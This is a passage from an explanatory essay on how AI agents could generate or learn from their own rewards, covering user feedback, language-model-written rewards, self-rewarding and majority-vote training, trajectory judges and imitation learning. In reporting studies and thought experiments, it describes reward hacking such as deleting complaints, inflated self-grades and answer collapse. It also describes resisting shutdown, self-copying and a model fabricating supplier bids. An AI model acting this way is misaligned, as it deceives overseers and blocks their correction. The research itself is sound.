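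To see how the correction could work, suppose the assistant in the shop is at first rewarded only for the day's profit. By pressuring customers, it makes $200 and gets six complaints, while an honest day would bring $150 and no complaints. The owner reads the complaints and reports being unhappy, and the network learns to subtract 20 from the reward for each complaint. The day of pressuring customers now scores 200 − 120 = 80 and the honest day scores 150, so the assistant has a reason to change.

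But suppose the assistant can delete complaints before anyone reads them. The bad day then scores 200 again, and the owner, pleased with the profit, gives feedback that strengthens the wrong behaviour.

### How far is the reward still the user's?

Steven Byrnes, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that problems like this defeat the proposal. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he gives the example of a fitness assistant that is rewarded for each step the user takes. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise and stop them from switching the assistant off. Adding the user's feedback to the reward doesn't solve the problem, because a capable enough agent could pressure or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.

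Byrnes also considers the slower process that adjusts the combination. On his reading, it might choose weights for 100 measurements based on whether the user presses a "good" or a "bad" button. He argues that this can't help if every possible set of weights leads a powerful agent to behave dangerously.

Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a bad reward step by step, as they do when colleagues game a target. For instance, if an agent was making too many paperclips, signs of human concern could change its reward before it used up the Earth's resources. They add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

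Correction of this kind depends on the user noticing the problem in time. Byrnes accepts that changing the reward and retraining works well today, but he expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it. He adds that an agent of this design plans with its value function, which may rate a new kind of plan wrongly. Normally the real reward corrects the value function afterwards, but this comes too late if the plan was to edit the reward or copy the agent to another computer.

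His conclusion is strongest for agents that are much better at planning than the people who supervise them. He gives examples, but no proof, for the claim that every combination is dangerous. But agents can hide misconduct without being superhuman, as in the simulated shop where Claude Opus 5 fabricated supplier bids.

The reward in this proposal is therefore the user's only in a limited sense. The user states the goal and can object to results they see. The network determines what counts as progress from day to day, and the designer decides which measurements the network receives and how strongly an objection changes the network. The customers, who bear some of the negative effects, influence the reward only if one of those measurements includes them.

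### Rewards written by a language model

A language model can also do some of the designer's work by writing the reward function for another learner. When DreamerV3 learned to find diamonds in Minecraft, people had decided which items along the way would earn a reward. *SCALAR* (Zabounidis, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to make such decisions in Craftax, a similar survival and crafting game.

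They divided the work because the two kinds of system have different weaknesses. Language models can describe roughly how to make a pickaxe but are poor at controlling a character one movement at a time. Reinforcement learning can acquire that control, but its trial and error rarely reaches a reward that comes after a long sequence of actions.

The language model first reads a guide to the game and proposes a set of skills. For each skill, it specifies what the agent needs beforehand, what the skill achieves and what it uses up. It then writes a piece of code that tests for success and another that computes the reward. For making a stone pickaxe, the reward could be

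r = (new pickaxe level − old level) + 0.01 × (old distance to crafting table − new distance)

The first part gives 1 for upgrading a wooden pickaxe to a stone one. The second gives 0.01 for each square the agent moves towards the table, so that it has some guidance before its first success. The agent gains nothing by walking back and forth, because each step away subtracts as much as a step towards the table adds. If the model had written code that rewarded being near the table instead, the agent could have collected reward by standing there.

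A planning program puts the skills in order, and PPO trains a policy for each one. The critic also counts rewards from later skills, which corrects some omissions in the code. For example, the reward for collecting iron doesn't depend on the agent's health. If the agent collects the iron but ends up weak and next to an enemy, it will probably fail at the next skill, so training makes that way of collecting iron less likely.

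After the agent's first successful attempts at a skill, the language model also compares what happened with its own specification and corrects the list of requirements. According to Zabounidis and colleagues, most earlier systems in which language models wrote rewards lacked this step, so an initial mistake could ruin the training without anyone finding out why. But the revision begins only after a success, so it can't correct a specification so wrong that the agent never succeeds.

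SCALAR collected a diamond in 88.2% of attempts at the simpler version of the game, 1.9 times the rate of the best competing method. In the full game, it reached an area called the Gnomish Mines in 9.1% of attempts, while the other methods never did. These figures measure the whole system, including the planner, so they don't show how much the written rewards contributed.

Once the language model has written the code, events in the game determine the reward, so it is more firmly grounded than a score that a model gives its own answer. People still supplied the task, the guide and a tidy description of the game that lists the agent's tools and its distance from every table. A shop owner could state the task in a sentence but would find it much harder to describe the shop this way, because no list of variables records whether a customer felt cheated.

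## What happens when language models train on their own judgements?

A language model can read an account of a day's trading and comment on whether a customer got a fair deal, which no list of game variables records. The model could therefore score its own work and train on the scores. People often find it easier to recognise a good answer than to write one, and if the same is true of a model, its judgement could improve its behaviour without an outside scorer. But the same network produces both the judgement and the behaviour, so they may share the same mistakes.

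### Grades, votes and confidence

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 70B write several answers to each instruction and then prompted it to grade them. They paired high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones and trained the model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in a pair more likely relative to the other. After three rounds, the model outranked Claude 2, Gemini Pro and an early GPT-4 on the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard, and it had also become better at grading. AlpacaEval uses a language model to compare answers, so the ranking doesn't show that the answers were more accurate. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that such methods performed poorly in mathematics, and instead has the model judge each step of a solution.

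Majority voting does away with marks. The method in *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, samples N solutions to a problem whose answer nobody has supplied and treats the most common final answer as correct. *TTVS* (2026), a later variant, writes the reward as

rᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = y*, otherwise 0

where aᵢ is the final answer of solution i and y* is the most common answer. *TTRL* reports that this worked nearly as well as training on the true answers, and that the trained model could beat the accuracy of the majority votes it had learned from.

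Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), rewards a model for being confident. *No Free Lunch* (2025) gives the formula:

r = (1/|y|) Σₜ D(U ‖ πₜ)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in the answer, πₜ is the model's probabilities for the token at position t, and U gives every possible token the same probability. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If there were only two possible tokens, an even split would score 0, a 60/40 split 0.02 and a 90/10 split 0.51. The formula doesn't use the right answer, yet *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* reports that Intuitor did as well in mathematics as GRPO with true answers, and sometimes did better on other tasks, such as writing code.

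In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues let a model set its own tasks but used a Python interpreter to check its solutions. The tasks are small programming puzzles, such as predicting what a program will output. The model also earns a reward for setting puzzles, which is larger for puzzles it solves less often, as long as it sometimes solves them. A puzzle it solves in one of four attempts earns 0.75, and one it solves in three of four earns 0.25.

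| Method | Source of the tasks | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Rewarding Language Models | The model, following human examples | The model's marks |
| TTRL | People | Agreement among the model's answers |
| Intuitor | People | The model's confidence |
| Absolute Zero | The model | A Python interpreter |

A language model can generate its own rewards by marking its answers, taking a vote among them or measuring its confidence in them. In Absolute Zero, the model generates its own tasks but learns from a verifiable reward. All of these methods start with a model already trained on human text, which supplies most of the knowledge behind its judgements.

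### When the majority is wrong

Suppose the shop assistant buys a drink for $3.00 and needs a price with a 25% margin, meaning that a quarter of the price is profit. The right price is $3.00 ÷ 0.75 = $4.00. A common mistake is to add 25% to the cost, which gives $3.75. Of ten sampled answers, six are $3.75, three are $4.00 and one is $3.25.

Majority voting gives a reward of 1 to each of the six wrong answers of $3.75 and 0 to the rest. Under GRPO, the six get an advantage of +0.82 and the other four get −1.22, so the correct answers get the same penalty as the careless $3.25. The update makes $3.75 more likely. If eight of the next ten answers are $3.75, the other two get an advantage of −2, so a correct answer gets a larger penalty than before. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer gains votes from one round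 to the next.

A majority vote over many sampled answers reliably picks the model's most probable answer, so sampling more helps only when that answer is right. Suppose every answer is either right or contains the same mistake. If each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority of 11 answers is right 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 answers about 98% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, those figures fall to 25% and 2%.

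The right answer can win a vote without a majority. A model that solves a problem in 30% of its attempts will usually pick the right answer by vote if its errors are scattered over dozens of different numbers. Arithmetic slips tend to scatter, but a misconception such as confusing margin with mark-up produces the same wrong number each time. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that on complex problems the majority may reflect a systematic bias of this kind. Voting is also riskier when there are few possible answers, because wrong attempts are more likely to agree, as they always do on a yes-or-no question such as whether to sign a contract.

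Scattered errors may also help explain how a model can improve on its own votes. Suppose that out of ten answers, two are wrong and identical, one is right, and the other seven are wrong and all different. The vote rewards the two identical answers and gives the right one 0, but it also correctly gives the other seven 0. Training on problems where the majority is right may also strengthen methods that the model can use on problems where the majority is wrong.

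*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) proposes giving positive rewards only when agreement is strong, and using negative labels to rule out some other answers. This keeps the model from reinforcing an answer that won only narrowly, but a widespread misconception could still be rewarded. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the field has lacked a formal account of when these votes are reliable, and that their reliability varies by prompt.

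*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* adds a check with an outside tool. In one of the paper's examples, this check corrects a popular wrong answer. In the shop example, a calculator would show that $3.75 leaves a margin of only 20%. But the model must still run the right calculation, because multiplying $3.00 by 1.25 would give $3.75 again and seem to confirm the mistake.

### Why rewards can rise while answers get worse

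Shafayat and colleagues (2025) tested longer training with voting in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* At first, their model improved about as much as one trained on true answers. Later its accuracy collapsed because it had learned to give the same final answer regardless of the question. If the model always answers "1", the vote is always unanimous and every attempt gets the maximum reward. GRPO can't undo this, because equal rewards within a group give it no learning signal.

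Three changes helped in the experiments. One was to stop training before the collapse, although choosing the right moment requires some questions with known answers. Another was to train on easier problems, where the majority is more often right. The third was to take the votes from the original model and keep them fixed, so that the model being trained couldn't increase its reward by changing the vote.

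Rewarding confidence has a similar weakness. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which offers theoretical guarantees for self-rewarding training, uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gives its own answer as the reward. An answer with a probability of 60% scores −0.51 and one with 30% scores −1.20, so training favours the answer that was already more likely. This helps when the model is usually right, but it makes the pricing mistake worse.

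Even when a model really improves, the reward may contribute little. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. The model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewards based on majority voting raised it by 27.1 points, and rewards based on true answers raised it by 29.1. Majority voting therefore beat random rewards by only 5.7 points on this model.

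Random rewards contain no information about mathematics. The researchers suggested that GRPO's limit on the size of each update tended to strengthen habits the model already had, including a useful habit of reasoning in computer code. Models from the Llama and OLMo families generally gained much less from random rewards. Anyone who claims that a self-generated reward works should therefore compare it with a random one and test it on more than one family of models.

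Models can also inflate their own grades when those grades determine their reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) reports that grades rose substantially in this setup without a matching gain in accuracy. The inflation was worst on tasks such as summarising, where quality is hard to check. It shrank when the grade no longer affected the reward, though some overconfidence remained. But a grade that doesn't affect the reward can't train the model, so the reward then has to come from another source.

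Yuan and colleagues' method compares answers with each other, so a general rise in scores affects it less. But comparison fails when the scores are too similar. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) shows that a judge that gives every attempt the same score adds nothing to GRPO's comparison.

### Agents that set and score their own tasks

The studies so far mostly concern single answers. *Towards Agentic Self-Learning LLMs in Search Environment* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to an agent that searches Wikipedia. A single model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote factual questions, searched for answers and judged whether they were correct. Training rotated through these three roles.

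The question writer's reward was the entropy of the judge's scores, which measures how mixed they are. If the judge accepts a share p of the attempts at a question, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A question that the judge marks as solved in four of eight attempts earns 1 bit. Seven out of eight earns 0.54, and eight out of eight earns 0. The writer therefore earns the most from questions that the searcher can answer about half the time, which leave the searcher room to improve.

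When the researchers did not train the judge, this reward worked for two rounds and then failed. The question writer began to write questions that were far too hard or had no answer. The judge scored these questions practically at random, so its scores were mixed, and the writer got a high reward for useless questions. The searcher stopped improving.

Training the judge in every round greatly reduced the problem and let the agent improve for longer, but progress still slowed. In the third round, the researchers gave the judge real examples of right and wrong answers, equal in size to 1% of the training data for Search-R1, a search agent trained on real questions. This improved the judge, whose ability had been limiting the whole system, and raised the agent's accuracy further.

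An unchanging judge caused trouble here, although unchanging votes helped Shafayat and colleagues. The votes covered a fixed set of questions, so the model could not alter them. A frozen judge must score new questions in every round, and training can lead the writer to questions the judge scores inaccurately. Intuitor also updates its judge, in a sense, because it measures confidence with the current model. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* presents this as a protection against reward hacking.

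Sun and colleagues report that their agent, trained without human-labelled data, eventually overtook Search-R1, while their versions of Absolute Zero and a similar method stopped improving in the third round. This is weak evidence against Absolute Zero as originally designed, because that system used a Python interpreter, which can check what a program outputs but not the answer to a factual question about Wikipedia.

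Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in November 2025, is an agent that plays video games. It first learned from recordings of people playing. In new games, a Gemini model then proposed tasks and estimated a reward for each attempt, and the agent trained on the results. DeepMind reported that the agent improved at tasks it had previously failed, without further human demonstrations. Because a separate model provided the rewards, they are self-generated only if that model counts as part of the agent.

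### Learning from hindsight

An agent can also add its own judgement to a reward from the environment. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RetroAgent*, had a model review each attempt and estimate what share of the task it had completed. They calculate the reward as

R = R(environment) + max(0, φ − Φ)

where φ is the estimate and Φ is the highest average success rate that any earlier group of attempts at the same task has reached. Suppose the agent must buy a pink shirt, and Φ is 0.25. It finds the right shirt but chooses the wrong colour, and it rates its progress at 0.6. The failed attempt gets a bonus of 0.35. Once the agent succeeds in 75% of attempts, the same partial progress earns no bonus.

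The model also writes down lessons from its attempts and receives some of them in later prompts. The table gives the percentage of tasks that the trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct agents completed. For the results in the last column, the researchers also trained the model to review its attempts, rewarding it when it correctly predicted whether an attempt had succeeded.

| Task | GRPO | RetroAgent, reviews not trained | RetroAgent, reviews trained |
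|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 77.3 | 91.7 | 95.6 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 66.9 | 78.9 | 82.3 |
| Box-pushing puzzles (Sokoban) | 11.2 | 32.6 | 38.3 |
| MineSweeper | 39.3 | 47.9 | 48.2 |

Only some of these gains come from self-generated rewards. In WebShop, changing how GRPO calculated discounted returns raised its success rate from 66.9% to 74.7%, using only the environment's reward. Adding the model's estimates of its progress raised it to 79.7%. When the researchers replaced those estimates with actual success or failure, the rate was 75.0%. The model's estimates therefore added about five points, and results varied by about three points between runs.

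When the model wasn't trained to review its attempts, its reviews became less accurate as its policy improved, even though they included the true outcome of each attempt. Training the reviews against those outcomes kept them accurate. Zhang and colleagues also found large gains over GRPO with Llama-3.1-8B, so the benefit isn't limited to Qwen. But training Llama's reviews reduced its success at Sokoban from 39.1% to 24.5%, possibly because learning to review interfered with learning to act.

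### Exploring before there is a task

An agent might also study its surroundings before it gets a task. In *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained models to explore a website and write notes about it. When the agent gets a task, it reads the notes as part of its prompt.

The exploration needs no reward once training is over, but the training does. The reward for a set of notes K is

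R(K) = success rate with K − success rate without K

If an agent answers 12 of 30 questions about a website correctly without the notes and 18 with them, the reward for the notes is 0.2. The researchers used 600 questions with known answers, covering 20 websites. They first had the model imitate the most useful explorations by a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then trained it for two rounds on the best of its own explorations.

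On new questions, the notes raised Qwen3-30B's success rate from 22.0% to 40.9% on the WebWalker benchmark and from 41.1% to 57.4% on WebVoyager. Prompting the untrained model to explore gave 19.5% and 40.8%, slightly worse than no exploration. The useful exploration therefore came from training on task success, measured against an outside set of answers, whereas the agents in the maze were rewarded for their own surprise.

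### Judging long sequences of actions

A shop assistant that scored its own week of work would have to judge hundreds of messages and orders. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge records of agents using tools. For each of 1,171 test items, the judge had to pick the better of two attempts at the same task. The best judge was right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was fairly stable for records below about 4,000 tokens, but above 32,000 tokens several judges did worse than chance. The judges included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, so newer models may do better.

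Judges often wrongly favoured agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly. They also gave credit for repeating a failed call without changing anything, and for completing a plan after the user had changed the request. An assistant trained on such judgements might learn to exploit these errors by taking actions that don't help the user.

When success is rare, even a fairly accurate judge can reward as many failures as successes. Suppose 10 of 100 attempts to sign a supplier succeed, and a judge is right about 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures. It rewards nine successes and nine failures. For comparison, the best judge in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) was 90.9% accurate on records of agents using phone apps.

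*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) argues that it is more dangerous for a judge to pass a failed attempt than to fail a successful one. This can happen when the judge accepts an agent's own claim of success. The paper proposes revising the judge's written instructions using a small set of attempts with known outcomes. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents in a real security incident had seemed mainly interested in how their scorer worked.

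*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how much a judge's accuracy can depend on what it examines. Mohammadi inserted faults into records from a simulated support desk, including four types that left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It flagged the fault-free versions just as often because it was reading the same text, so it wasn't detecting the faults. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 fault-free records. The support desk was much simpler than a real shop, so this doesn't show that checking each step solves the problem of judging long records.

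A judge can also use a reference solution. In *AgentEvolver* (2025), an agent explores, sets itself tasks and keeps solutions it finds along the way, and the judge checks later attempts against the essential steps of those solutions. Judging long attempts is still a challenge, according to the paper. Fixed rules can replace judges, but they can be too strict. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) compared automatic scores with expert opinions on more than 1,300 attempts at web tasks and found that rule-based checks tended to reject many valid attempts.

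### Learning from consequences without a reward

If self-generated scores are so easy to exploit, an agent might do better to learn from the consequences of its actions without scoring them. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) describes two ways to do this, neither of which uses a reward. In both, the agent tries some alternative actions at points in an expert's demonstration and observes what happens. In the first, it learns to predict these results, which gives it a kind of world model. In the second, a model writes an explanation of why the expert's action led to a better result, and the agent learns to reproduce both the explanation and the action.

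In *Agentic Critical Training*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that the version with explanations is still imitation, because the agent copies a finished argument instead of working out which action is better. In their method, the agent sees the expert's action and one of its own alternatives in random order. It reasons about them and receives a reward of 1 if it chooses the expert's. It then learns from the demonstrations in the usual way.

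The table compares this with plain imitation and with the explanation version of Early Experience. ALFWorld scores are percentages of tasks completed, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science experiments, is scored out of 100.

| Model and task | Imitation | Early Experience | Critical training, then imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 85.7 | 86.4 | 89.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 21.9 | 22.8 | 32.9 |
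| Olmo-3-7B, ALFWorld | 62.6 | 42.6 | 74.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B, ScienceWorld | 8.1 | 9.0 | 10.4 |

These findings support the objection to copying explanations, but they don't test the version of Early Experience in which the agent predicts the results of its actions. The reward in critical training also comes from the expert's choices rather than from the agent itself, and Liu and colleagues assume those choices are usually better than the agent's. If the shop assistant thought of a better price than the expert's, it would get no reward for preferring it.

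## Can a model trained to imitate people act towards a goal?

The language-model agents described so far began by imitating people and learned from rewards only later, if at all. If imitation alone can produce an agent that works towards a goal, reward may only improve an ability the agent already has. The clearest test is a base model, which has learned only to predict text. Sutton says such a model has no goals, but people with goals wrote much of the text it learned from.

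### Inferring the writer's goal

Andreas (2022) argues in *Language Models as Agent Models* that a model predicting the next word can infer what sort of person probably wrote the text so far, including that person's beliefs and goals, and that this inference can shape what the model writes next. He disagrees with critics, who often conclude that a language model can't represent what a writer is trying to do because it is trained only on documents, without access to the intentions behind them.

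Suppose half the buyers who write to a drinks supplier mainly want a low price and half want quick delivery. One email begins with an offer to wait until March. If 40% of the price-seekers write such a sentence but only 5% of the buyers in a hurry do, there is an 89% chance that this writer wants a low price (0.40 ÷ 0.45). A good predictor will probably continue the email with a request for a discount. In general,

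P(next words | text) = Σ P(next words | g, text) × P(g | text)

where g is a possible goal of the writer and the sum runs over all such goals. The model needn't calculate this sum, but a perfect predictor's output would agree with it. A prompt that states a goal makes one value of g far more likely than the rest. If the model then writes the emails that a competent buyer would write, and software sends them, the supplier has to deal with something that acts like a competent buyer.

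Andreas makes this claim only in what he calls a narrow sense, and he describes the models of 2022 as error-prone. The formula also shows a limit of imitation, since it favours what the writer would probably do, whether or not that works. Given the opening of a poor negotiator's email, a perfect predictor negotiates poorly. A prompt can ask for an expert instead, but the model then imitates experts as they appear in its training text, and this kind of training does not favour strategies that would beat theirs.

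### Is every token a small reward?

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel argues that imitation and reinforcement learning are not really different in kind. He describes imitation as reinforcement learning with a very short horizon, in which each episode lasts one token. The model guesses the next token and earns a reward based on how well it predicted the real one.

For a single token, ordinary text prediction is nearly equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward for matching the text. Suppose the model picks a token at random according to its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if the token matches. On average, the REINFORCE rule then moves the weights in the same direction as text prediction, but the size of the update differs. If the model gave the right token a probability of 10%, the average update is a tenth as large, because the model picks that token and gets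 the reward only a tenth of the time.

The comparison fails when one action changes what comes next. During pre-training, the text continues with the author's words whatever the model predicted. If the author accepted a supplier's offer and the model predicted a refusal, the next sentence still follows from the acceptance, so the model gets no feedback on what a refusal would have led to. When the model is in use, the supplier receives the refusal and replies to it. Sutton made a related point when he told Patel that the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will give it in response. Because pre-training scores each token separately, it also gives the model no credit for a message that leads to a good result months later.

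A model trained to imitate people can still make far-sighted choices. Someone who signs a contract in January to get a result in December has already worked out that signing leads to that result. A model that predicts that person's words well copies the choice without having learned why it is a good one. This works as long as the model stays in situations where its training text contains good choices.

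Patel accepts the objection that matching a person's words is not the same as getting something right. But he thinks it matters more whether imitation helps a model learn from real results afterwards, and he is surely right that it does. A model that picked at random from 100,000 tokens would have one chance in 10¹⁵ of producing a given three-token answer, so it would almost never earn a reward. DeepSeek's base model could already solve some of the AIME problems before its reward training began. Patel adds that starting from human examples need not limit a system much, since AlphaGo learned from human games and still became superhuman, although AlphaZero was stronger without them.

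Sutton objected that imitation can't give a model prior knowledge. He argued that prior knowledge is a first guess at the truth, and that without a goal there is no truth to guess at. Like his complaint about goals, this objection fully applies only to base models. But Patel's account of how developers make an agent is closer to Sutton's than it first appears. Patel says they build a model that purely imitates and then use reinforcement learning to make it "a coherent agent with goals".

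### How small errors add up

A common argument that models can't reliably complete long tasks applies to any agent that sometimes makes mistakes. If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single error ruins the task, it completes t steps with probability pᵗ. At 1% error per step, it completes 100 steps 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula to reach a more hopeful conclusion. They solve it for H, the number of steps at which the chance of success falls to a chosen level s:

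H ≈ ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 61% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 95% | about 6,930 |

Raising an agent's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it complete tasks ten times as long, though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps. Improvements can therefore matter a great deal even when they seem to be levelling off.

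Both readings assume that the error rate stays constant and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues adopt these assumptions only for illustration, and note that LeCun made similar ones in 2023. Correction changes the result a lot. If an agent errs in 1% of its steps but notices and undoes nine out of ten errors in time, only 0.1% of steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 500 steps rises from 0.7% to 61%. Some errors are harder to undo than others. A shop assistant can correct a wrong price within minutes, but can't as easily recover a payment to a fraudulent supplier.

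### Situations the expert never got into

The special problem for an imitator is that its error rate may rise after its first mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how much this can cost. Let J be the total expected cost of a run of T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1. If ε is how often the learner departs from the expert in situations that the expert gets into, then

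J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

The T² comes from multiplying two factors of T. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the run is at most Tε, and after a mistake the learner may be in a situation that the demonstrations never covered, where it can go on making mistakes for up to T more steps. For example, an assistant that has studied a careful shopkeeper has never seen how to deal with an overdrawn account, because the shopkeeper never had one. With an ε of 0.001, the bound, T²ε, is 10 for 100 steps and 40 for 200.

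The obvious remedy is to let the learner make its own mistakes and have the expert show it what to do next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) introduced a method called DAgger that does this. The learner first imitates some of the expert's runs. It then acts for itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken. The method adds these labels to the earlier data, trains the learner on everything and repeats. DAgger did better than earlier approaches to imitation at teaching programs to steer a car in a racing game and to play Super Mario Bros.

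For a learner trained on its own situations, the bound becomes

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

Here ε is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 2 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.2 over 100 steps and 0.4 over 200. But if even the expert couldn't recover from a wrong action, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

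DAgger needs no reward, but it does need an expert, such as a shopkeeper, to say what to do in every odd situation the model gets into, which is a lot of work. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, but uses a score instead of the expert's corrections. Some of its benefit for language models may therefore come from practising in the situations their own actions lead to, rather than from predicting reward.

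Plain imitation can also do much better than the T² bound suggests. Suppose the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, and the learner must choose one of a million policies, including the expert's, to use at every step. The learner watches 1,000 complete runs and chooses a policy that matches every action. A policy that would differ from the expert's in more than 2% of runs has less than a two-in-a-billion chance of passing this test (0.98¹⁰⁰⁰), so the chance that any such policy among the million passes is below 0.2%.

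The length of a run doesn't appear in this calculation, because a longer demonstration also gives more chances to rule out a bad candidate. The learner will almost certainly match the expert from start to finish in at least 98% of runs, so its average extra penalty is at most 2% of the largest penalty possible in a run. This bound grows at most in proportion to the run length T, and it doesn't grow at all if the total penalty for a run has a fixed limit.

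The conditions are hard to meet, though. Human writers don't all follow one policy, and a model may not be able to represent what they do. Writers also know things they don't write down, which causes a different kind of error.

### Mistaking an action for evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) opens with an imagined conversation between a customer and a fast-food assistant. The customer asks what is on the menu, and the assistant answers cheeseburgers. The customer corrects it and says tacos, and the assistant agrees, but when the customer asks again, it answers cheeseburgers. The model treats its own statements as if a knowledgeable person had written them.

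A model trained to imitate an expert can mistake its own actions for evidence of what the expert knows. Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion and illustrate it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The model learns from an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box, so when the expert reaches for box 1, the model can reasonably infer that the prize is there. When the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks box 1 at random, applies the same inference to its own choice, and becomes certain that it will win, although its chance is still 50%.

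This is the inference that Andreas credits to language models, applied to the wrong writer. Words from a person who knows the menu are evidence about the menu, but words from the model are not. The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, meaning that the model updates its beliefs on what an action leads to and never on the fact that it chose the action. If θ is the hidden fact, a is the action and o is what the model then observes, the two ways of updating are

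Deluded: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

Correct: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The correct version leaves out P(a | θ), the chance that an expert who knew the truth would have acted this way.

Ortega and colleagues also tried both versions on a choice among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best one 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. Its belief that machine 3 is the best should fall from 20% to 8%. If it counts its own choice as evidence, its belief rises to 33% even though it lost. The researchers show three runs of 20 rounds for each version. Two of the three imitators that counted their own choices as evidence settled mostly on a wrong machine, while all three that didn't were mainly playing the best one by the end.

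Teaching a model to do this properly requires an expert to be present, as DAgger does. In the researchers' scheme, the model acts first, and an expert who knows the hidden fact then reveals what they would have done. Recordings of an expert aren't enough, because once the model opens a different box from the one the expert opened, the rest of the recording no longer matches the model's situation. More recordings don't solve this, and the researchers called it an open problem.

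The problem is minor when the model can observe enough to work out the hidden fact. An assistant that can look up the menu has little reason to rely on its own earlier guess, and assistants with tools can often look things up. Reward training probably helps too, since a model that trusts its own guesses will fail tasks when they are wrong, but this is an inference that Ortega and colleagues did not test.

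### Asking for a high score

Models trained by imitation copy bad decisions along with good ones. One way to address this is to tell the model how well each recorded attempt turned out. Decision Transformer, a method from 2021, trains a network on sequences that list the return (the total reward still to come), the state and the action at every step. The network learns to predict each action from what precedes it. When a user asks for a high return, the network produces actions that went with high returns in the records. Return-conditioned models treat reinforcement learning as sequence prediction, much like language modeling, and don't need a critic to estimate future returns.

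However, a high return may have come from luck. Suppose the shop has records of 1,000 months. In 900 of them, the manager placed an ordinary order and made $100. In the other 100, the manager bought a huge stock of festival drinks, which made $1,000 in each of the 10 months with good weather and lost $200 in each of the other 90. Every record of a $1,000 month contains the festival order, so a model asked for $1,000 will place that order every time and lose an average of $80 a month. It would do better if asked for $100, because it would then place the ordinary order.

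Circumstances that the model can't see have a similar effect. Suppose shops on busy streets order 100 drinks a day and earn $200, while shops on quiet streets order 20 and earn $40. A model running a quiet shop is asked to earn $200, so it orders 100 drinks and can't sell most of them. As Ortega and colleagues explain, choosing the target is an action, but the model wrongly treats the target as information about its circumstances, in this case as evidence that the shop is on a busy street.

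This problem doesn't arise in a game with no hidden information where each action always has the same result. In other cases, a designer can label each action with its average result, which here is −$80 for the festival order and $100 for the ordinary one. A request for the best result then leads to the ordinary order. But someone has to estimate those averages for every situation, and an estimate of an action's average return is a value function, so this method again needs a critic, now to label the data. Prompting a language model to act like the most profitable shopkeeper in the city could lead to the same kind of bad bet, if the most profitable shopkeepers are mostly the lucky ones.

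### Models that see their own errors

An agent's context fills with its own past actions, including mistakes. If a model predicts text by inferring what kind of writer produced it, a context full of errors should lead it to make more of them. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

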